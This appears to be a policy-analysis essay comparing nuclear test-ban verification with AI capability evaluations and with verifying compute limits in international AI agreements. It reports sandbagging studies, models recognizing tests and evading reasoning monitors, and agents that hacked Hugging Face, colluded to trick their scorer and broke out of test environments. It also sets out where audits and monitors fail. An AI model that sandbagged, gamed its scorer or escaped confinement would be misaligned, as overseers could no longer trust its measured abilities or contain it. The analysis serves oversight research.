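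A state could also reduce the risk of detection by testing at lower yields. To keep the total risk of five tests at 10 percent, it would have to cut the risk of each to about 2 percent. If the detection curve has a spread of 0.2 magnitude units and magnitude rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in yield, the explosions would need to be only about 30 percent smaller. For hydronuclear tests the risk may be far lower. At a risk of 0.1 percent each, a series as long as the 46 American experiments would have only a 4.5 percent chance of detection.

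The chances of detecting each test are probably not independent, because a state might use the same cavity each time. Suppose the state does not know how well its site is monitored, and the risk per test is equally likely to be 18 or 2 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but the risk of detection over five tests falls from 41 to 36 percent. If there were instead a 10 percent chance that every test at the site would be detected, and a 90 percent chance that none would be, the risk would stay at 10 percent however many tests the state carried out. But once monitors detected one test, they could use its recording as a template to search their archives for the others.

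The calculation also assumes that detection has consequences. If only one detection in four led to a convincing identification and a penalty, the risk of punishment over five tests would be about 12 percent. A station recorded a signal from Lop Nor in 2020, but more than six years later experts still cannot say whether an explosion caused it.

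## How reliably evaluations detect dangerous AI capabilities

Before releasing a new model, AI companies use capability evaluations to test whether it can do specific dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given a test too weak to bring it out. Similarly, when a seismic network records nothing, there may have been no nuclear test, or the explosion may have been too small to detect.

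### From a named danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company sets capability thresholds for its AI models. Staff first write a threat model, which describes how an AI system could cause severe harm, and then derive the thresholds from it. For biological weapons, an AI model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

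Testers cannot ask a novice to build a real weapon, so they use safer tasks as stand-ins, such as questions about solving laboratory problems. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, a process called elicitation. OpenAI does this by using the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through many steps.

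OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. An internal group reviews the results and either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper study, such as tests by outside experts. The company's leaders make the final decision.

### The detection threshold of an evaluation

An evaluation also has a detection threshold, which is the lowest level of ability that it would detect with a stated probability, such as 90 percent. Suppose testers give a model 100 independent tasks and raise the alarm if it completes at least 60.

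| Model's success rate under test | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3% |
| 55% | 18% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 65% | 88% |
| 70% | 99% |

A model with a success rate of about 66 percent has a 90 percent chance of triggering the alarm. This calculation accounts for luck but not for poor elicitation. If a model could complete 70 percent of the tasks with good elicitation but completes only 55 percent with the testers' methods, the chance of an alarm drops from 99 to 18 percent. Using more tasks would lower it further. With 1,000 tasks and an alarm at 600 successes, the chance would be below 0.1 percent, because the testers would be measuring the misleading 55 percent rate more precisely.

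OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses, but gives no figures for either. To measure how often an evaluation misses an ability, testers need models whose true ability they already know.

### Weak elicitation

Small changes in method can greatly change an evaluation's result. A model that solves a problem on 10 percent of its attempts has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Testers who allow one attempt may therefore conclude that the model cannot solve a problem that a user would probably get it to solve within ten. In an October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as choosing the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had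 seriously underestimated its models was low.

People who want to misuse a model may also try harder than the company did when testing it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts this and calls for cautious evaluations, except for AI research, where the company doubts that anyone would put in much more effort than it does.

OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better scaffolds keep appearing. Testers can retest an old model with new techniques, much as seismologists found small Soviet nuclear tests in old recordings, but by then people may have been using the model for months.

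### Tasks that do not match the danger

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the intended property) from ecological validity (whether the test setting resembles real use). A test can fail on either count. For example, a model that answers laboratory questions perfectly may be little help to a novice who lacks the manual skill to do the work, in which case its high score would be a false alarm. A model that fails a long task alone might succeed with a person correcting its mistakes, so a test without that person could miss the danger.

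The mismatch between what evaluations measure and what a threshold describes is greatest for AI research. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, plausibly because of automated research. No set of tasks measures that directly. Even when the threshold was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

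On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the newer threshold. A day earlier it had judged, though without certainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The two statements are compatible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based the announcement on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything it had observed in current ones.

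### What 300 failures show

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in 300 independent trials. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5 percent when p is about 0.01. So at 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, the model would succeed about 10,000 times in a million attempts.

| Trials without a success | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
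| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But to show that it is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials, which is too many if an expert has to grade each answer.

The trials must also be independent. If testers give a model 30 tasks ten times each, and its ten attempts at a task nearly always have the same result, they learn little more from the 300 trials than they would from 30, and the limit is close to 10 percent.

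A low success rate matters most when a user can easily tell which attempts worked. At a 1 percent success rate, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Someone trying to break into a computer can see at once which attempt worked, but someone following bad laboratory instructions may waste weeks on each failure.

### Models that recognize a test

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way under test as in use, but many models can distinguish the two. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use. It scored them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading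 commercial models also scored well above 0.5.

To check whether a model has recognized a test, developers often search its answers and written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are a useful warning sign, but their absence is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used this check, cautioned that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

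Recognizing a test lowers a model's score only if the model also acts differently. *The Evaluation Differential* cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which models did act differently. A model covertly misbehaved more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. But these experiments measured how a model tends to behave, and a model that behaves better under observation does not necessarily hide its capabilities.

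Testers can make evaluations more realistic, for example by replaying a real work session and adding the test at the end, a method described in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). This helps less with dangerous abilities, because the task itself can reveal that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model given such a task could therefore reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the setting.

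### Searches for hidden abilities

A model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. To find out whether testers would notice, researchers train models to hide an ability and ask other people to find it. Because the researchers know which ability is hidden, these models serve the same purpose as the explosions of known yield that seismologists use to calibrate their formulas.

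*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise, run at the AI Security Institute with two other organizations. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to work out which ones. The second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and using probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models.

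| Stage | Underperforming models found | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After the first stage, the testers were confident that only one of the five models was fit for release, but that model was one of the two hiding abilities. They caught it in the second stage but lost confidence in their correct verdict on the other model that was hiding abilities. In an easier practice round with five different models, they also missed one of the two that underperformed.

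Training was the most successful method. After the researchers trained the underperforming models on a single correct answer to a question from the test, both showed their full ability. The testers did not have time to try this on the test where the second model was underperforming, and the researchers did not confirm that it worked until after the exercise, when everyone knew the answers. Training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

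That is a serious problem for catching a dishonest model, but a smaller one for measuring a dangerous ability. A company can train every model on correct examples and use the higher score, whatever caused the improvement. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now. However, it requires correct examples of the dangerous task, and training on other tasks did not reveal the hidden abilities.

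The exercise was too small to measure a detection rate, since finding one model out of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Both underperforming models came from the same older model, and the researchers had trained them to underperform. A model that hid an ability without being trained to might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal what it was doing, or harder, because it could resist the training used to expose it.

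*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which, 16 to 36 percent of the time, leading models underperformed without alerting monitors that read their reasoning. Probes do not depend on what a model writes, but their results vary between models and they struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

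More capable models may be harder to test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a general-knowledge test, then told the models to aim for particular lower scores. Models that reasoned and followed instructions better were more prone to underperform when told to. This shows that they can control their scores on instruction, but not that they would choose to underperform.

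These experiments work because the researchers know what the model can do. *Propensities Please* (2026), for example, tells a model that an ordinary data-analysis test checks for a dangerous ability, and counts only questions that the model has already answered correctly without that warning. Testers who give a new model a genuinely dangerous task have no earlier score to compare with the result.

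### What the companies require before ruling out a capability

The safety frameworks of the three leading American developers differ most in how they decide when to test again.

| Company | Safety margin | Frequency of testing | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No fixed scores, but the AI research threshold can be met by expected progress | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models | Required if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the company's oversight trust requests it |
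| OpenAI (April 2025) | Alarm scores set in advance, with results treated as a lower bound | Before each release that might cross a threshold, and sometimes during development | If OpenAI wants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible" |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before a critical level | Before a new leading model's first outside release, then after significant improvements | "Where appropriate" |

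Google DeepMind ties its safety margin to the frequency of testing. The alarm should go off before a model could reach the critical level between two assessments, so roughly

margin = rate of improvement × time between assessments

If scores rise by 4 points a month and assessments are three months apart, the alert threshold has to be at least 12 points below the critical level. If scores start rising twice as fast, the company must either double that margin or test twice as often. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when progress is fast, but it does not give a figure for the margin.

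If a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold. This makes sense if the test was too easy, but the company making that judgement also wants to release the model.

Anthropic once had a numerical margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" to allow for model growth between tests. In its 2024 review, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because the available methods could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing elicitation. Better tests are worth some delay, but the longer interval requires a larger margin.

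OpenAI has the most explicit plan for sandbagging. If a model's scores differ significantly from its performance in real conditions, the company will either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. The second option is safer only if the estimate is high enough, and the experiments on hidden abilities are too small to show how high it needs to be.

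All three companies leave the final decision to their own managers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework", though they welcomed its more detailed reports. They also recount Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's policy, found limited outside accountability. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, governments judge the data for themselves.

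### Whether the warning is adequate

OpenAI's testing of its model Astra is good evidence that evaluations can give useful warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and expanded its monitoring. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later with stronger protections.

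The first warning therefore came 27 days before release, and OpenAI acted on it without waiting for proof. That is a sensible rule when tests can miss dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

But Astra was a relatively easy case, because a computer can often check whether an attack worked and the model showed its ability within days. A model that performed badly, either on purpose or because of poor elicitation, would not have caused the same alarm.

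A warning also helps only if the safeguards work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had not yet judged any model Critical, but it had already rated earlier models High for cyberattacks, a level that includes automated attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, so the break-in does not necessarily mean that the evaluations had failed.

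The break-in also showed that AI agents, unlike the explosions seismologists monitor, can try to find out how they are being measured. An August investigation by the independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had worked together for days to trick the program that scored them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

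The case against relying on evaluations is strongest when a company uses them to show that a model lacks an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it acknowledges that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes or change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks. Better tests could reduce these doubts, but the small experiments done so far on hidden abilities don't show by how much.

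Under the standard of effective verification used in the test-ban debate, a warning has to come early enough for a response. A late discovery may still be useful if a model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can restrict or withdraw it, but a company cannot recall a model that anyone has been free to download. Faster progress leaves less time to respond in either case. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

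Evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. One verified success on a test of a dangerous capability can be enough to justify stronger safeguards. A failure is convincing evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed, including by training it on correct examples, and left a safety margin for better methods that users will discover later.

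## Detecting violations of an agreement to limit AI

An evaluation can test only a model that its developer makes available. If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would also need to know whether anyone was secretly training a more powerful model than the agreement allowed. No such agreement exists, but researchers have worked out in some detail how governments might verify one.

Most proposals limit the computing used for training, because a leading model needs thousands of specialized chips for months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing hardware is easier to detect, restrict and measure than data or algorithms, which people can copy. The strictest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic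 operations. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. Three other proposals put the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

### The record of nuclear inspections

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties had no known major failures, though an undetected violation would not appear in that record. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on the sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the system because Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

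The agency still depends on outside help to find secret sites. Baker counted four states where the agency had investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In three, it investigated mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had special powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

Baker concluded that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they prepared by developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets and setting up a limited early inspection system that they could expand quickly. Chip production is much more concentrated than uranium production, which makes it easier to monitor. But AI training leaves no obvious equivalent to the distinctive particles that inspectors can collect from uranium enrichment.

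### What outsiders can see

| Evidence | What it can show | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and cooling equipment | None |
| Sales records | Who bought the chips | Help from manufacturers and sellers |
| Electricity data | A large load that runs day and night | Help from power companies |
| Staff | Secret projects and false declarations | Whistleblowers, interviews or spies |
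| Chips in a data centre | Whether declared chips are present | Entry to the building |
| Training records | What the chips computed | Monitoring devices or secure logs |
| Model weights, the numbers set by training | Which model the training produced | The model, or a trusted computer that holds it |
| Evaluations | Some of what the model can do | Permission to run the model |

Outside evidence can reveal a data centre without showing whether its work is legal. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Electricity data can help distinguish training a model from answering users' questions, because the two draw power in different patterns. But power use does not show what the model can do, and even an evaluation with full access may miss a dangerous ability.

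### Chip accounting

Chip accounting means keeping a list of every advanced AI chip and its location. This looks feasible for new chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) considers this more promising than searching for secret data centres.

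Existing chips are harder to account for. Researchers usually count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

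Smuggling is one way chips go missing from such a count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 percent of the world's stock. In one suspected case, a Singaporean company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

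If China joined an agreement and declared its smuggled chips, other governments could not use official sales records to check that the declaration was complete.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its proposed agreement between the United States and China, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), assumes the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. About 20 million chips exist today, so roughly 300,000 would remain unlocated, less than half of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggled chips alone.

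### Sampling the list

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. They could pick serial numbers at random, have the operator produce those chips, and check each for prohibited use. If a share f of the listed chips is in violation, the chance that n independent checks miss all of them follows the same formula as a run of failed evaluation trials:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of chips are in violation, 300 random checks have about a 5 percent chance of missing all of them. However, 1 percent of 20 million chips is 200,000, which is a very large violation. Detecting a smaller one as reliably would require many more checks.

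| Chips in violation, out of 20 million | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed for 95% detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 5% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 22% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 60,000 |

Baker used a similar formula for a future world with 2.5 billion chips. Inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation that used 10,000 chips for a year, or 58,000 if the violation used 100,000 chips. Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 165,000 items a year, including seals, so 580,000 would be about three and a half times as many as they examine now.

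The calculation fails when the violating chips are missing from the list, because inspectors could check every listed chip and still find no violation.

Even when the list is complete, checks can miss violations for other reasons. If each check detects a violation only half the time, the chance of missing all of them in the 300-check example rises from 5 to 22 percent. If detection is instead perfect, but each check shows only that day's use and the chips break the rules on one day in ten, the chance rises from 5 to 74 percent. A secure log of past use would solve this second problem.

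Detection also depends on which sites inspectors visit. Suppose all the violating chips are in one of 100 equally large data centres, and inspectors take their 300 chips from three centres chosen at random. They will miss the violation 97 percent of the time because they won't visit the centre where it is happening.

### Checks inside declared data centres

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

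In one method, the operator declares its data, code and results. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the work on a trusted computer to see whether the results match. They then compare the total declared work with what the data centre could have done, judging by its power use. A gap may mean that some chips did undeclared work.

The size of project that power monitoring could miss depends on how well inspectors can predict a data centre's power use. In a 100-megawatt data centre, an uncertainty of 5 percent could conceal 5 megawatts, enough for about 3,000 H100s and their cooling. On the assumptions in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), one H100 can perform about 2.5 × 10²² operations a year, so 3,000 could perform about 7.5 × 10²⁵, or 75 times the limit in the MIRI draft.

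Another approach is to stop the results of secret work from leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable to compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data change. Auditors could later demand the original data and check them against the code. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests also recomputing the data centre's outputs, so that less than 0.01 percent of the outgoing data could carry a hidden message. If the centre sent out a gigabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take almost four months to leak at that rate. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the model out on a drive.

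Most of this equipment is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### The search for undeclared data centres

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a trial cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They add that satellites cannot rule out even sites with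 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner actively conceals them.

A developer could also divide the work among many small sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and periodically exchanges updates with the others. The MIRI draft requires registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the draft did not deal adequately with networks of smaller clusters.

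Parshall examined whether electricity data could reveal such sites in the United States. Sixteen H100s use about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 households, and they run day and night. This constant load would stand out on a separate meter, since most businesses use much less power at night. In British Columbia, the power company compared readings from its lines and meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s, and the company cut the thefts by more than 80 percent.

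A hidden site that draws its power through the meter of a factory or large office would be harder to notice. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to conceal 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random, and the table shows how many visits a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years.

| Training run (operations) | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | Hidden 2,048-chip sites | Inspections a year |
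| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 |

A large project is easier to find because it needs more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. Most of these inspection totals look practical, since American workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. But if a developer hid the small sites only in very large buildings, finding the smallest run would take about 40,000 inspections.

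These figures assume that inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit it, that the electricity data are accurate, and that the site uses the public grid. This is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's site, but a state hiding its own project could falsify the data or build a separate power supply.

### How large a violation matters, and how soon

The standard of effective verification from the test-ban debate requires monitors to find a violation while there is still time to respond. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a test ban and the United States asked for seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than a result from seismology. Governments would have to make the same kind of judgement about AI.

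The computing limit determines how small a project inspectors have to find.

| Limit (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power with cooling | Detectable by satellite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 40 | 64 kW | No |
| 10²⁵ | 400 | 640 kW | No |
| 10²⁶ | 4,000 | 6.4 MW | Doubtful |
| 10²⁷ | 40,000 | 64 MW | Yes, if at one site and not concealed |

Satellites are suited only to verifying the loosest limits. A larger project is easier to see but finishes sooner. On Parshall's assumptions, 20,000 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁷ operations, and 200,000 would need about ten weeks if they worked together efficiently, so an annual inspection could easily come too late. Daley warns that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but doesn't serve as a warning.

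The AI Futures Project estimates that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Yet 300,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about seven weeks. Both figures can be right only if a decisive advantage requires far more computing than a single run of 10²⁷ operations.

Detection also has to deter. In Parshall's model, a developer cheats if

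p < G / (G + C)

where p is again the chance of getting caught, G the gain and C the penalty. A 95 percent chance of detection would deter a developer unless the gain was more than 19 times the penalty. But the formula assumes that a developer who gets caught loses the gain. If the developer keeps a copy of the model, as a state keeps what it learns from a nuclear test, even certain detection deters only when the penalty is larger than the gain.

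### Better algorithms

A training limit also becomes outdated, because better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the number of chips needed after t years is

N = N₀ / gᵗ

Parshall uses a threefold improvement per year as the current rate of progress. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take only about 120 in four years, and a project that a satellite can see today would almost fit in a shipping container. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50 percent a year, the model would still need about 2,000 H100s after four years.

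The yield of a useful nuclear test changes much more slowly than the limit in an AI agreement would have to, because the yield depends on the physics of fission and fusion. A seismic network that can detect a militarily important test today will probably still be able to do so in 20 years. An AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, so it would cover more chips, buildings and people who use the chips for legitimate purposes.

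Rapid progress also shortens the time inspectors have to detect a training run, because developers have little reason to start a long run if a later one, with better chips and algorithms, would overtake it. Parshall puts the longest worthwhile run at about four and a half months at today's pace, or two years under an agreement that slowed progress. A limit on training may also miss some gains in capability. Daley notes that reasoning models can acquire new abilities by using more computing power when they answer, without a new training run.

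### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a legal right of access to AI models, though not for verifying a treaty. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

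The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test in October, when the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the law applied, and some argued that an exemption for research covered the companies' tests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

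Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had asked questions but not opened a formal case. It knew which incidents to ask about because both companies had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments. Its strongest threat is exclusion from the European market, which would matter little to a secret government project.

### Optimists and doubters

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technological advances. They believe that, with serious effort, rules for AI in data centres could be verifiable within a few years. Their analysis deliberately uses pessimistic technical and political assumptions. Parshall also considers the search for hidden sites within one country "tractable if not perfect".

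Koopmanschap and Barten are similarly hopeful about tracking new chips and monitoring declared data centres, since governments could halt chip production or shut a data centre down as a last resort. They doubt that anyone could keep finding hidden data centres as the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI falls. Even the account of Plan A accepts that an agreement between rivals would become impossible to verify once a few scattered supercomputers were enough to train a dangerous model. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long verification would work.

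Daley doubts that better technology would solve the verification problem, because monitoring data could reveal how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, or which data centres do military work. A state that fears such leaks will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Better analysis can make this worse by extracting more secrets from the same data.

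Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate, and measure what each method detects and what information it leaks. Scientists from many countries did similar work for the test ban, but it took them two decades.
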